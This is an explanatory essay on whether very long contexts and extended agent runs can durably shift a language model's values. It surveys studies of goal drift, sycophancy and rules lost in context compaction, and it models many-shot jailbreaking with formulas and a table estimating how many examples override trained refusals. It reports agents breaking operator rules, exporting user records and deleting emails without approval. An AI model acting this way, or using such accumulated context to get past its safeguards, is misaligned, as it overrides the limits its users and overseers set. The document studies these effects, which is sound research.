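# Whether very long contexts and extended agent runs make in-context value change durable

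## What is fixed in the weights and what lives in the context

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents that carry out long tasks all use this loop.

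A language model uses its weights and its context to produce each token. The weights are the many billions of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to any input. The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next token, up to a limit called the context window. In symbols, the model computes p(y | c, θ), the probability of a next token y given the context c and the weights θ. During ordinary use, θ stays the same and c grows. Whatever the model reads, does or concludes during a task can affect its next step only through c.

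Whether a very long context could shift a model's values as strongly and lastingly as training does depends on how much the context c can shift them while the weights θ stay fixed, and on what remains once c is gone.

### Dispositions from training, behaviour from text

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error L and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The weights θ become θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to the weights and η is a small step size. Later, developers train the model on examples of the behavior they want, or they use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the model's answers and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more likely.

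The effects of training are present from the first token of every conversation because the same weights θ enter every calculation. A model trained to refuse help with nerve agents will refuse in a conversation today and in another next month, though neither contains any trace of the other. This tendency is a trained disposition, which means that training causes the model to prefer or refuse certain things in a fresh context, one that holds little more than a first request.

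Text in the context changes behaviour too, sometimes drastically. Suppose a user types five English words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, and then a sixth English word alone. A capable model will supply the sixth word backwards, even though its weights haven't changed. If the user opens a new conversation and types only the sixth word, nothing in the context would lead the model to reverse it. Researchers call this in-context learning, though "learning" slightly overstates it, since the effect doesn't outlast the text that produced it.

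A model's weights do not change during use, but its values may still change. The weights define a function from contexts to outputs rather than a list of behaviours, and training on a vast range of writing has made that function extremely sensitive to what came before. A trained disposition describes the function's output on fresh contexts, which are a small family of its possible inputs. The model is not guaranteed to show the same preference when the input is half a million tokens long and full of its own earlier work. However, a preference that depends on those tokens has no obvious way to persist without them.

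Businesses that build on language models routinely rely on this sensitivity. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, which can include a goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a model the portfolio manager of a fictional investment firm and told it in the system prompt to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the firm held. This assigned goal exists only in the context, and if someone deleted the line, nothing in the weights would restore it. The refusal to help with nerve agents doesn't depend on any such line. So an agent that stops minimising emissions halfway through a task has abandoned an instruction, whereas an agent that starts helping with what its training taught it to refuse has departed from a disposition. Writers often describe both as an AI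 "losing its values", and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Words like "goal" and "value" also need care. Arike and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means they treat the system as a rational agent with goals because doing so can yield useful predictions. They make no claim about its inner states. They also score what the agent buys and sells instead of asking about its goals, since a model's account of its own motives may be unfaithful.

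### What an agent run adds

An agent run is one continuous task in which a model acts through tools over many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separates the agent, which is the model together with the method for turning its outputs into actions, from the harness, the software around it. The harness sends the context to the model, which writes some reasoning and a request, for example to run a program's tests. The harness runs the tests, appends the request and the result to the context, and sends the whole context back to begin the next step. Each running copy of the model, or instance, builds up its own context.

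The system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as an agent run gets longer. If the system prompt has s tokens and each step adds k, its share after n steps is s/(s + nk). With a 2,000-token system prompt and 1,000-token steps, the operator's instructions make up two thirds of the context after the first step, about 2% after a hundred steps and 0.4% after five hundred. The rest is the model's own writing and whatever the tools returned, which may include web pages, error messages and emails from strangers. Share of text is a poor measure of influence, since one sentence can affect the model's behavior more than many pages of other text, but the shrinking share is the simplest reason to suspect that length might matter.

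The model also rereads this record at every step. Over n steps it processes roughly ns + kn²/2 input tokens, so input grows with the square of the number of steps, while output grows only linearly. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million in the firm's test suite. That ratio of about 100 to 1 is roughly what one would expect from agents that work this way.

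Chen and colleagues complain, with some justification, that the field uses "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. On their definitions, a task has a long horizon if it requires many actions, and a model has a long context if it can attend to many tokens at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available at a later one, whether word for word in the context, in an external store such as a file or database, or in the weights. Any of these can occur without the others. A harness can carry a model through a very long task on a short context by summarising earlier steps, and a system with an enormous context window has no long-term memory if each new session begins empty. Anyone who argues that large context windows make changes in values last has to account for that second case.

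### Means that turn into ends

People often want something at first as a means to something else, then come to want it for its own sake. Money, the standard example, has no appeal to an infant, but it repeatedly comes just before things people enjoy, and some people end up accumulating it with no purchase in mind. Writers on AI risk call this process intrinsification and worry that an artificial agent could go through something similar. Arike and colleagues consider a system that adopts money or power as a means to its original goal, then keeps pursuing it permanently and drifts away from that goal.

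The original idea relies on an analogy with reinforcement learning. If certain conditions regularly accompany success during training, training may reinforce pursuing those conditions as well as success itself. An agent that did better whenever it had more resources might finish training with a preference for resources, which in this version of the idea would be stored in its weights.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to raise funds for a hospital, and the agent spends three thousand steps doing so while its weights stay fixed. If it then keeps raising funds after the hospital has all it can use, the cause must be in its context, which holds three thousand examples of choosing money, in the model's own words, and one mention of the hospital near the top. This only partly resembles the human case, because repeated association changes a person's brain but only adds text to the agent's context.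 Whether the added text can have the same effect is an empirical question. Arike and colleagues took a first step towards answering it by having agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one. They regard intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes an end in itself, as chiefly a concern for advanced agents that act in open-ended environments for long periods, and offer their tests as a way to study early signs of it.

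Reflection could either counter a change in values or reinforce it. Current models write out reasoning as they work, and whatever the harness keeps of that reasoning becomes part of the context for every later step. At step two thousand, the fundraising agent might write that the money is for the hospital, that the hospital has enough, and that it is time to stop. That sentence would then stay in the context as a reason to stop. Or the agent might write that funds have helped at every stage so far and that securing more is always sound policy. That would provide a justification for what had been a habit, and later steps could build on it.

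### The scale in late 2026

These possibilities matter mainly because contexts can now be long. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis puts at roughly 1,500 A4 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice the normal rate for all of its input and one and a half times the normal rate for its output, so operators have reason to keep contexts well below the limit.

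Ordinary agent tasks take minutes or hours. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 44.1 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis suite, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a September 2026 model, OpenAI estimated roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2025, the trading agents of Arike and colleagues ran past 100,000 tokens, about a tenth of a present-day context window. Faster and longer runs can fill a whole window. At the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, a model writing without pause would produce a million tokens in about two hours and forty minutes. Real runs pause for tools, and harnesses do not keep everything in context, so this is only a rough guide to when a run outgrows its window.

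Discussions of long runs often cite a much larger number that measures something different, the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025. By the end of 2025 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to a January note on the limits of the measure (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing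 tasks. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's update to its time horizon plot added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months.

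A horizon of about five hours describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the model runs. METR says in the notes to its measurements that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a five-hour task in about an hour.

The figure is also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, that means a range of about two to eleven hours. The tasks are also mostly self-contained software work. METR acknowledged in the January note that none of the tasks in its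 earlier suite involved back-and-forth with a human, so the time-horizon trend is weak evidence about runs in which people keep writing to the agent and pressing it to change course.

Rising METR time horizons mean that models are succeeding at more work where late steps depend on early ones and an operator cannot simply wipe the context every hour. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

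When such a run approaches the limit of the window, the harness can replace the older part of the context with a summary and let the agent continue. This is called compaction. Chen and colleagues note that summarising or discarding earlier material puts correctness at some risk. A value or goal that exists only in the context will last only as long as the summaries include it.

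## What would count as durable value change, and the argument that long contexts produce it

Value change is a shift in what a model treats as worth pursuing for its own sake, inferred from its choices across varied situations. A single act isn't enough evidence of it. If an agent deletes files that its user told it to leave alone, its values may have changed, or a summary of the earlier context may have left out the instruction. A pattern of acts might show which explanation is right.

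Under that definition, saving money because a project is over budget doesn't count as a value change, because it is only a new means to an old end. An agent that had really come to value profit should favour it when it picks a supplier or advises a charity, as well as on the trading desk where it has spent the last thousand steps. The definition relies on choices because the preferences that models state often diverge from what they do, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

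A model's choices can also be used to measure value change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) builds on the fact that a model limited to a single-token answer chooses among options by the same rule as the conditional logit, a standard model of choice in economics. The probability of picking option i is exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), where uᵢ is the utility of option i, and the log-odds of i over j are uᵢ − uⱼ. In principle, someone could estimate these utilities at the start of a run and again half a million tokens later to see which had moved. The models in that study rarely had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), so their preferences were orderly enough to measure. Whether the same preferences hold when a model deliberates before choosing, as agents often do, is still open.

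A model must also have values before they can change. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein attribute a goal to a system only if its outputs are steady enough that promoting the goal is the best explanation of them. If a model's preference flips whenever someone rewords the question, a flip after a long conversation is very little evidence that its values have changed.

### What can pass for a change in values

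The obvious way to check whether an agent has forgotten an instruction is to restore it. If the agent goes back to leaving the files alone, its values probably never changed.

Some role-play may count as value change. A model that writes cruel lines for a cruel baron has only done what the user wanted. *ANIMASK* (2026) describes a simulation in which models play characters from books and scripts, with a control that removes the assigned persona at each decision point. Where the two versions differed, the model was more cautious without the persona. But *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a study of whether language models have anything like good and bad feelings, separates this kind of role-play from a deeper kind, described by the "persona selection" hypothesis, in which the helpful Assistant is itself a character that the model acts out. If that's right, a long run that moved the model from the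 Assistant to some other character would change everything that "its values" could refer to, and calling the result role-play would not make the change less serious. The practical test is whether the model drops the part when the story ends or when someone asks it a sincere question.

A new factual belief can change a model's behaviour without changing its values. A model that advises a hospital may recommend a different drug after reading a trial, while still favouring whatever helps the patient. A tester can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values by telling the model which facts to assume. If the model goes back to the old drug when told to assume that the old drug works better, only its beliefs had changed.

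Agreement to please a user, which researchers call sycophancy, might be expected to disappear when the model thinks the user won't see its answer, which would distinguish it from a real change of mind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on four frontier models. It took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a user's claim that a wrong answer was right. The models were told in one condition that the user would see their answer, and in the other that only a private grader would. The claim pulled them towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both. On factual questions, at least, the models seem to give a user's bare assertion too much weight as evidence. *BASIL* (2025) offers a Bayesian framework for measuring this excess by separating sycophantic shifts from the updating that the evidence justifies.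 Value questions rarely have an answer key or an agreed measure of evidence, but a tester can still vary who the model thinks will see its answer.

Plain error can also look like drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had coding agents work through twelve tasks under a rule in the system prompt. One rule required the agents to write passwords directly into the code for convenience in testing. Two of the three models broke it more often as the tasks went on, even though nobody was arguing against it. The models may simply have been getting worse at following the rule, since a second check for violations the agent had explicitly planned didn't confirm them.

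### When a broken instruction is the training showing through

The main experiment by Saebo and colleagues shows why losing an assigned goal and losing a trained disposition need separate explanations. They gave an agent a rule and planted arguments against it in code comments. In one version, the rule was to save time by reusing a cached login, and the comments gave reasons to check the login again before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and did so in every run by the ninth task. When the rule instead favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model drifted little.

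A more natural reading is that training had given the model a preference for security, the operator had told it to act against that preference, and the comments gave it reasons to follow the preference anyway, even though a chart of rule-breaking over time makes this look like an agent losing its values. The drift was real and happened over a long context, but it left the trained disposition with more control over the agent's behaviour. Some of the asymmetry may come from the comments, since someone arguing for privacy or security can cite auditors and fines, which someone arguing for speed mostly can't. Training also doesn't always favour caution. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy when comments about data quality led it to export user records without anonymising them, against its rule, and it said so openly in its messages.

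Arike and colleagues noticed something similar while designing their trading simulation. Messages that pressed the agent to abandon its assigned goal worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train for. For example, an email saying the agent could help pension funds by favouring profit worked better than a blunt demand. The researchers tested only goals given in prompts and recommend that others study goals that come from training.

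Researchers can sort most of this evidence by checking whether the original behaviour appears in a fresh context with no system prompt. If it does, training produced it, and its disappearance during a long run would be evidence that the context had overridden a trained disposition. If it doesn't, the run has only weakened the model's adherence to an instruction.

### Tests of durability

By the same check, no change confined to one context is durable without qualification. As long as nobody alters the weights θ, the distribution p(y | c₀, θ) for a fresh context c₀ is the same after a long run as before it, so a fresh context restores the trained disposition by construction. It is more useful to ask how long a change lasts and what it lasts through, such as the next fifty turns, three compactions, or as long as a memory file exists. Trained dispositions aren't permanent either, since later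 training can remove them, but until then they persist across every conversation.

Six tests, roughly in order of how much a pass would show, give the word some content:

1. Later turns: the change is still there after the conversation has moved to other subjects.
2. Correction: it holds when someone challenges it or restates the original instruction.
3. Unrelated choices: it affects decisions that have nothing to do with the material that produced it.
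4. Compaction: it is still there once a summary has replaced that material.
5. Other instances: it appears in running copies, of the same model or another, that never saw the original material.
6. Weights: it appears in a fresh context, because someone has trained a model on the record.

A change can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. For example, a sentence in a shared file could reach a hundred instances, and each could abandon it at the first objection. The tests involving correction and unrelated choices measure how deep a change goes, while the other four measure how far it extends.

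Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, ran a version of the test of later turns. They asked small models for a stance on a controversial claim, argued against it, and asked again immediately and then after eight unrelated questions and answers. With GPT-4.1 nano, the stance changed and did not revert in 63% to 69% of trials, depending on the persuasive tactic. But the baseline, which used no tactic, also produced a lasting change in 52% of trials. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline figure was 87%, higher than for any of the tactics. Without a baseline, a researcher could mistake a model's unstable answers for lasting persuasion.

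The best precedent for testing depth comes from work on beliefs, which shows that a change can affect distant choices and still collapse when someone questions it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, either through the most convincing system prompt they could find or by training the model on thousands of documents that assumed the fact. Both methods generalized well. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for example, the model used the false temperature. But when a second model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the trained model mostly held on to it, except where it contradicted basic knowledge.

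In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to close this gap by training a single model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Its beliefs were sturdier than those of an ordinary prompted model, but they still gave way to pushback more than beliefs trained in directly. Both studies concern facts, and values might behave differently, but the same method can be used to test values by comparing how an in-context change and a trained disposition respond to the same challenge.

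The "resists correction" criterion also needs care, because a model that never changes its position isn't a good standard. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, and half of those suggestions were right. To count as durable, a change in values should withstand a bare "are you sure?" but still respond to a good argument.

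To count as evidence of a changed value, unrelated choices would have to move in the direction that the new value predicts. Jeong and colleagues found that agents exposed to persuasion on an irrelevant topic spent 56% longer on a later web research task and visited 16% more domains. That is a measurable effect on unrelated work, but browsing for longer doesn't serve any particular value.

### Three cases

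The first case is a fund manager agent with the goal of cutting emissions that keeps pursuing profit after a temporary profit goal has ended, as several of the agents tested by Arike and colleagues did. This passes the test of later turns in a limited sense, since the behaviour outlasts the instruction for it. But the operator assigned both goals, so the agent has not lost a trained disposition, and nobody has shown that such an agent would favour profit outside the trading task. The drift may also have a more mundane explanation, because drift scores also rose when Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier actions with meaningless text, which is unlikely to have taught it to value profit. To make a case for changed values, a tester would have to interrupt the agent with a different kind of decision, such as whether a clinic should raise its fees, and find that its answers had moved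 towards profit there too.

The second case is a model persuaded by a sound argument. Suppose a user convinces a model, over ten turns, that the interests of people not yet born should count as much as those of people alive now. This changes how much the model counts different people's interests, whereas learning that a proposed dam would last two centuries would change its advice about the dam but not its values. The change should show in its advice on pensions and nuclear waste as well as dams. If it does, this is a real change in values that passes the test of unrelated choices. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift in a similar before-and-after way, as the move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated one. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas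 and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases. They measured this immediately afterwards and leave open how long such shifts last. Compaction would be a useful test, because a summary might keep the conclusion and lose the argument, leaving the model with a position it could no longer defend. The next user's conversation would begin without the conclusion or the argument.

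The third case, an agent whose summary dropped a rule, has the clearest evidence. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when prompted only to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the rule. When the user restated the rule, the number fell to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the cause more sharply by comparing two kinds of summary. Agents overstepped their limits 0% of the time when the summary kept the limits and 87% when it left them out.

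These agents lost an instruction, but the loss can look like a change of character because the agent works as hard as before with less restraint. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), summaries in real sessions dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The loss can also last, since each later summary builds on one that no longer contains the rule. An agent's behaviour can therefore change durably while its values stay the same. The persuaded model is the opposite case, because its change in values may be temporary.

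### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that long contexts produce durable value change is seldom set out in full. It needs something like the following:

1. Evidence in the context adds up, and enough of it outweighs what training put in the weights.
2. What it shifts is the model's values, and not only its behaviour on the task at hand.
3. The model's own conclusions, once they are in the context, count as further evidence.
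4. Real conversations and agent runs supply enough of this evidence, mostly in one direction.
5. The resulting change outlasts its cause.

Therefore, long conversations and agent runs can change a model's values durably.

Rejecting each premise weakens the argument differently. If the claim about the model's own conclusions is false, the argument still holds wherever outside material is plentiful, but it is much weaker for an agent working alone. If only the claim about outlasting the cause is false, long contexts still change values, but operators can undo the change by starting again. If the claim that values shift is false, the argument is only about habits.

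Premise 1 rests on arithmetic. If training makes a model a million times more likely to refuse a request than to comply, and each piece of contrary text multiplies the odds of complying by 1.1, then about 145 pieces bring the odds to even, and a million-token window has room for many more. This assumes that every piece counts as much as the last, but a hundred restatements of one point aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Some measured drift also doesn't build up at all. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models unrelated personal questions at many points in 57 long coding sessions. The models' manner had already shifted by the first tenth of a session, and the shift then shrank slightly.

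Ding and colleagues' findings give evidence both for and against premise 2. After hours of debugging, some models that would normally disclaim any preference named a favourite programming language when asked. The work had affected answers to questions that weren't about it, as a change in values would. But the change was mostly in tone and willingness to express a preference, its measured size depended heavily on which model did the scoring, and transcripts of unrelated sessions produced a comparable shift. It is hard to conclude from this that the models acquired a particular value. Sutradhar and Roger's results give another reason for doubt. When an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Models can act on what is in their context while still identifying it as something they were given.

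Premise 3 is plausible because a model reads its own earlier reasoning through the same mechanism as any other text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models that had resisted outside pressure almost perfectly began to drift when they had to continue a weaker model's record as if it were their own. The objection from probability theory is that a conclusion drawn from material already in the context contains no new information, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from reading it again. The premise therefore depends on models departing from that ideal by counting the same evidence twice.

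Premise 4 requires real use to supply enough one-sided evidence, and whether it does depends more on the world than on models. In the premise's favour, agent runs are repetitive, and Saebo and colleagues found that violations tended to rise with the number of steps when planted comments kept pushing the same way. But their agents mostly kept to their rules without such comments, and ordinary work is full of interruptions, failed tests and users who change the subject. Arike and colleagues also concede that realistic deployments are unlikely to involve pressure as explicit and persistent as theirs.

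Whether premise 5 is true depends on what counts as the cause. If the cause is all the text that bears on the change, removing it necessarily restores the trained disposition, so the premise is false as long as the weights stay fixed. If the cause is only the original material, such as a persuader's speech, the premise can be true, because the speech may have left behind a summary, a note in a file or a commitment in the model's own words. Ding and colleagues offer some support for the second reading. They found that the average shift in manner hardly changed across 169 compactions, so whatever sustained it had survived the summaries. They also found that a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the original manner in nearly every model. This is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences and some of the questions asked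 for exactly those. It still suggests that the shift was less durable than a trained refusal has to be, since a refusal would be of little use if 78 tokens could reverse it.

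## How evidence in the context competes with a trained disposition

Premise 1, that enough evidence in the context outweighs training, is the easiest part of the argument to test. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) by filling the contexts of some of the best models then available, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, with examples of behaviour that training had suppressed. A "shot" is one example in the context, and "jailbreaking" means getting a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. The behaviour became steadily more likely as the examples accumulated, and the increase followed a simple curve.

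### The curve, and what training does to it

The curve is a power law. Let L(n) be the negative log-probability of the suppressed answer after n examples, which is large when the answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. Then

L(n) ≈ C·n^(−r) + K

where C sets the starting level, the exponent r sets how fast L falls, and K is a floor. If K is negligible and r is 0.5, four times as many examples halve L. Anil and colleagues found the same form on ordinary tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions, so the effect isn't peculiar to harmful behaviour.

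Safety training shifted this curve without changing its slope. Rylan Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, said that further training raised the number of examples needed but kept the same scaling law. In the formula, C rises and r stays the same. Lowering L to a given target takes about (C/L)^(1/r) examples, so with r at 0.5, training that doubles C quadruples the number needed. Because this increase is a fixed multiple, a large enough context window can hold the extra examples. This was good evidence for premise 1, since it suggested that developers could postpone the point where examples override training but couldn't remove it.

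A replication weakened that conclusion. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They then trained the model further on about 4,000 examples, some of which showed a long run of bad answers followed by a proper one. This time the slope changed. For one behaviour, insulting the user, it went from −0.013 to 0.001 on logarithmic axes, which is flat within measurement error, so additional examples no longer made insults more likely. The model still learned an unrelated number task from its context about as well as before, so the training hadn't just made it ignore its context.

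The slope stayed negative on one set of harmful questions, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the retrained model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times what its window could hold. They think their training worked better than earlier attempts because it included examples in varied formats. Without that variety, the resistance didn't extend beyond the training set. They also concede that a flat curve might turn downward with more examples than they could fit into 8,192 tokens. So training can change how strongly examples influence the model, at least over short contexts, but a flat curve over 48 examples is weak evidence about what happens at a million tokens.

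### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, offers an explanation of why examples and training trade off at all. Suppose a text could continue in one of two ways, with the answers of a careful assistant or those of a reckless one. Training sets the prior odds, say 20,000 to 1 in favour of careful answers in a fresh context. Every reckless answer already in the text is likelier if the text is of the reckless kind, so it multiplies the odds in that direction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

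log-odds of the reckless behaviour = prior log-odds + evidence from the examples

The log-odds are negative while the trained behaviour is more likely, and zero when the two are equally likely.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formula for the whole learning curve. If a behaviour has prior probability ρ and gives each example probability P, its weight after n examples is ρ·Pⁿ. With two competing behaviours, the log-odds start at log(ρ₁/ρ₀) and rise linearly, by log(P₁/P₀) per example. A fitted coefficient multiplies n, because a long example may carry more information than a short one. The formula separates two effects that training might have on an unwanted behaviour, lowering its prior ρ₁, which makes it rare in fresh contexts, or altering P₁, which is what the model has learned about the behaviour itself.

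To see which had happened in a real model, Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained only to predict text and one that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. The instruction training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted odds came to favour it in both versions. This agrees with the 2024 finding that safety training moves the starting point.

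Heavier training may change more than the prior. The same researchers trained small models from scratch on sequences from five random generators, then trained them further on just one of the five. A little further training mostly changed the prior. More of it also lowered the probabilities the models gave to sequences from the other four generators, and larger models needed more of it before those sequences stopped having an effect in context. When the researchers instead trained on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, the learning curve changed shape so much that every formula they tried fitted it less well. They suggest that instruction training may leave a model's knowledge of unwanted behaviour intact because developers spend so little computation on it compared with the original training. If they are right, that knowledge might not stay intact under more instruction training.

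None of this requires a model to do Bayesian reasoning internally. Across seven models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, against 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim that language models are Bayesian learners. In their small models, however, the Bayesian formula was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, and claims about very long contexts depend on this kind of prediction.

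### Why the switch is sudden

In practice, evidence in a context seems to accumulate more slowly than a straight line. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into the Bayesian account by assuming that each example counts for less than the one before. If the nth example adds A·n^(−a) to the log-odds, then N examples together add roughly A·N^(1−a)/(1−a). Writing g for A/(1−a) and b for the prior log-odds gives

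log-odds(N) = b + g·N^(1−a)

The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), an S-shaped curve that is steep when the log-odds are close to zero and nearly flat when they are far from it. With the illustrative values b = −10, g = 1 and a = 0.5, the log-odds after 25 examples are −5 and the probability is 0.7%, so a tester who stopped there would almost never see the behaviour. The probability reaches 12% after 64 examples, 50% after 100, 88% after 144 and 99.3% after 225. The behaviour appears to flip even though each example adds less evidence than the last.

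A stronger prior delays the switch and makes it more abrupt relative to the length of the context. With b at −50, the probability is still only 12% after 2,304 examples, but it reaches 88% by 2,704. In this model, when a context is filling up with contrary examples, a long record of good behaviour is poor evidence that the behaviour will continue.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets corresponded to psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two to moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They placed up to 128 questions in the context, each with the answer that fitted the persona, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new one the same way. (Whether a model that answers like this has changed its values, or has only learned how to fill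 in the questionnaire, is a separate issue.)

They also intervened on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They calculated the average difference in activations between answers that fitted the persona and answers that didn't, then added some multiple m of that difference while the model was running. According to their theory, this adds a fixed amount h·m to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so it acts like a change in the prior. Setting the total to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour switches:

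N* = [−(b + h·m)/g]^(1/(1−a))

For example, with b = −20, g = 1 and a = 0.5, the switch comes at 400 examples. An intervention that adds 5 to the log-odds lowers this to 225, and one that subtracts 5 raises it to 625. The real models behaved similarly, with the curve moving left or right depending on the strength of the intervention, but very strong interventions pushed the answers towards chance.

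The formula's predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. Predicted and measured switch points correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and at 0.91 for Qwen. The formula also worked on a task with no persona, in which the examples attached the wrong labels to sentences of financial news, though the model needed many more examples to switch. The 70B model took on the personas after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models did.

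These correlations are weak evidence about contexts thousands of examples long. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on held-out intervention strengths, not on held-out longer contexts. They chose behaviours they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which excludes the dispositions that would be hardest to overcome. They also fitted the formula to averages over many random sequences of examples, so in a single conversation the model may switch earlier or later than the formula predicts.

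### How much text a strong disposition would take

The same formula gives a rough idea of the lengths involved. The table below again uses g = 1 and a = 0.5, and assumes that each example takes 500 tokens. These values are illustrative and were not measured on a real disposition. The last column assumes that every example adds 1 to the log-odds, with no diminishing returns.

| Prior log-odds | Odds against the behaviour | Examples and tokens needed, diminishing returns | Examples and tokens needed, no diminishing returns |
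|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | about 22,000 to 1 | 100 (50,000 tokens) | 10 (5,000 tokens) |
| −20 | about 485 million to 1 | 400 (200,000 tokens) | 20 (10,000 tokens) |
| −50 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 2,500 (1.25 million tokens) | 50 (25,000 tokens) |

All three dispositions would give way within the first 25,000 tokens of a million-token window if every piece of text counted equally, but the strongest would survive the whole window if each additional piece counted for less. In the earlier calculation, 145 pieces of text were enough to overcome odds of a million to one. If the nth piece counted only 1/√n as much as the first, it would take more than 5,000.

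Larger windows also bring diminishing returns. When a is 0.5, the prior that a context can overcome grows with the square root of its length, so a window ten times as long overcomes log-odds only about three times as large. A million-token window would hold 2,000 of these examples and overcome prior log-odds of about −45.

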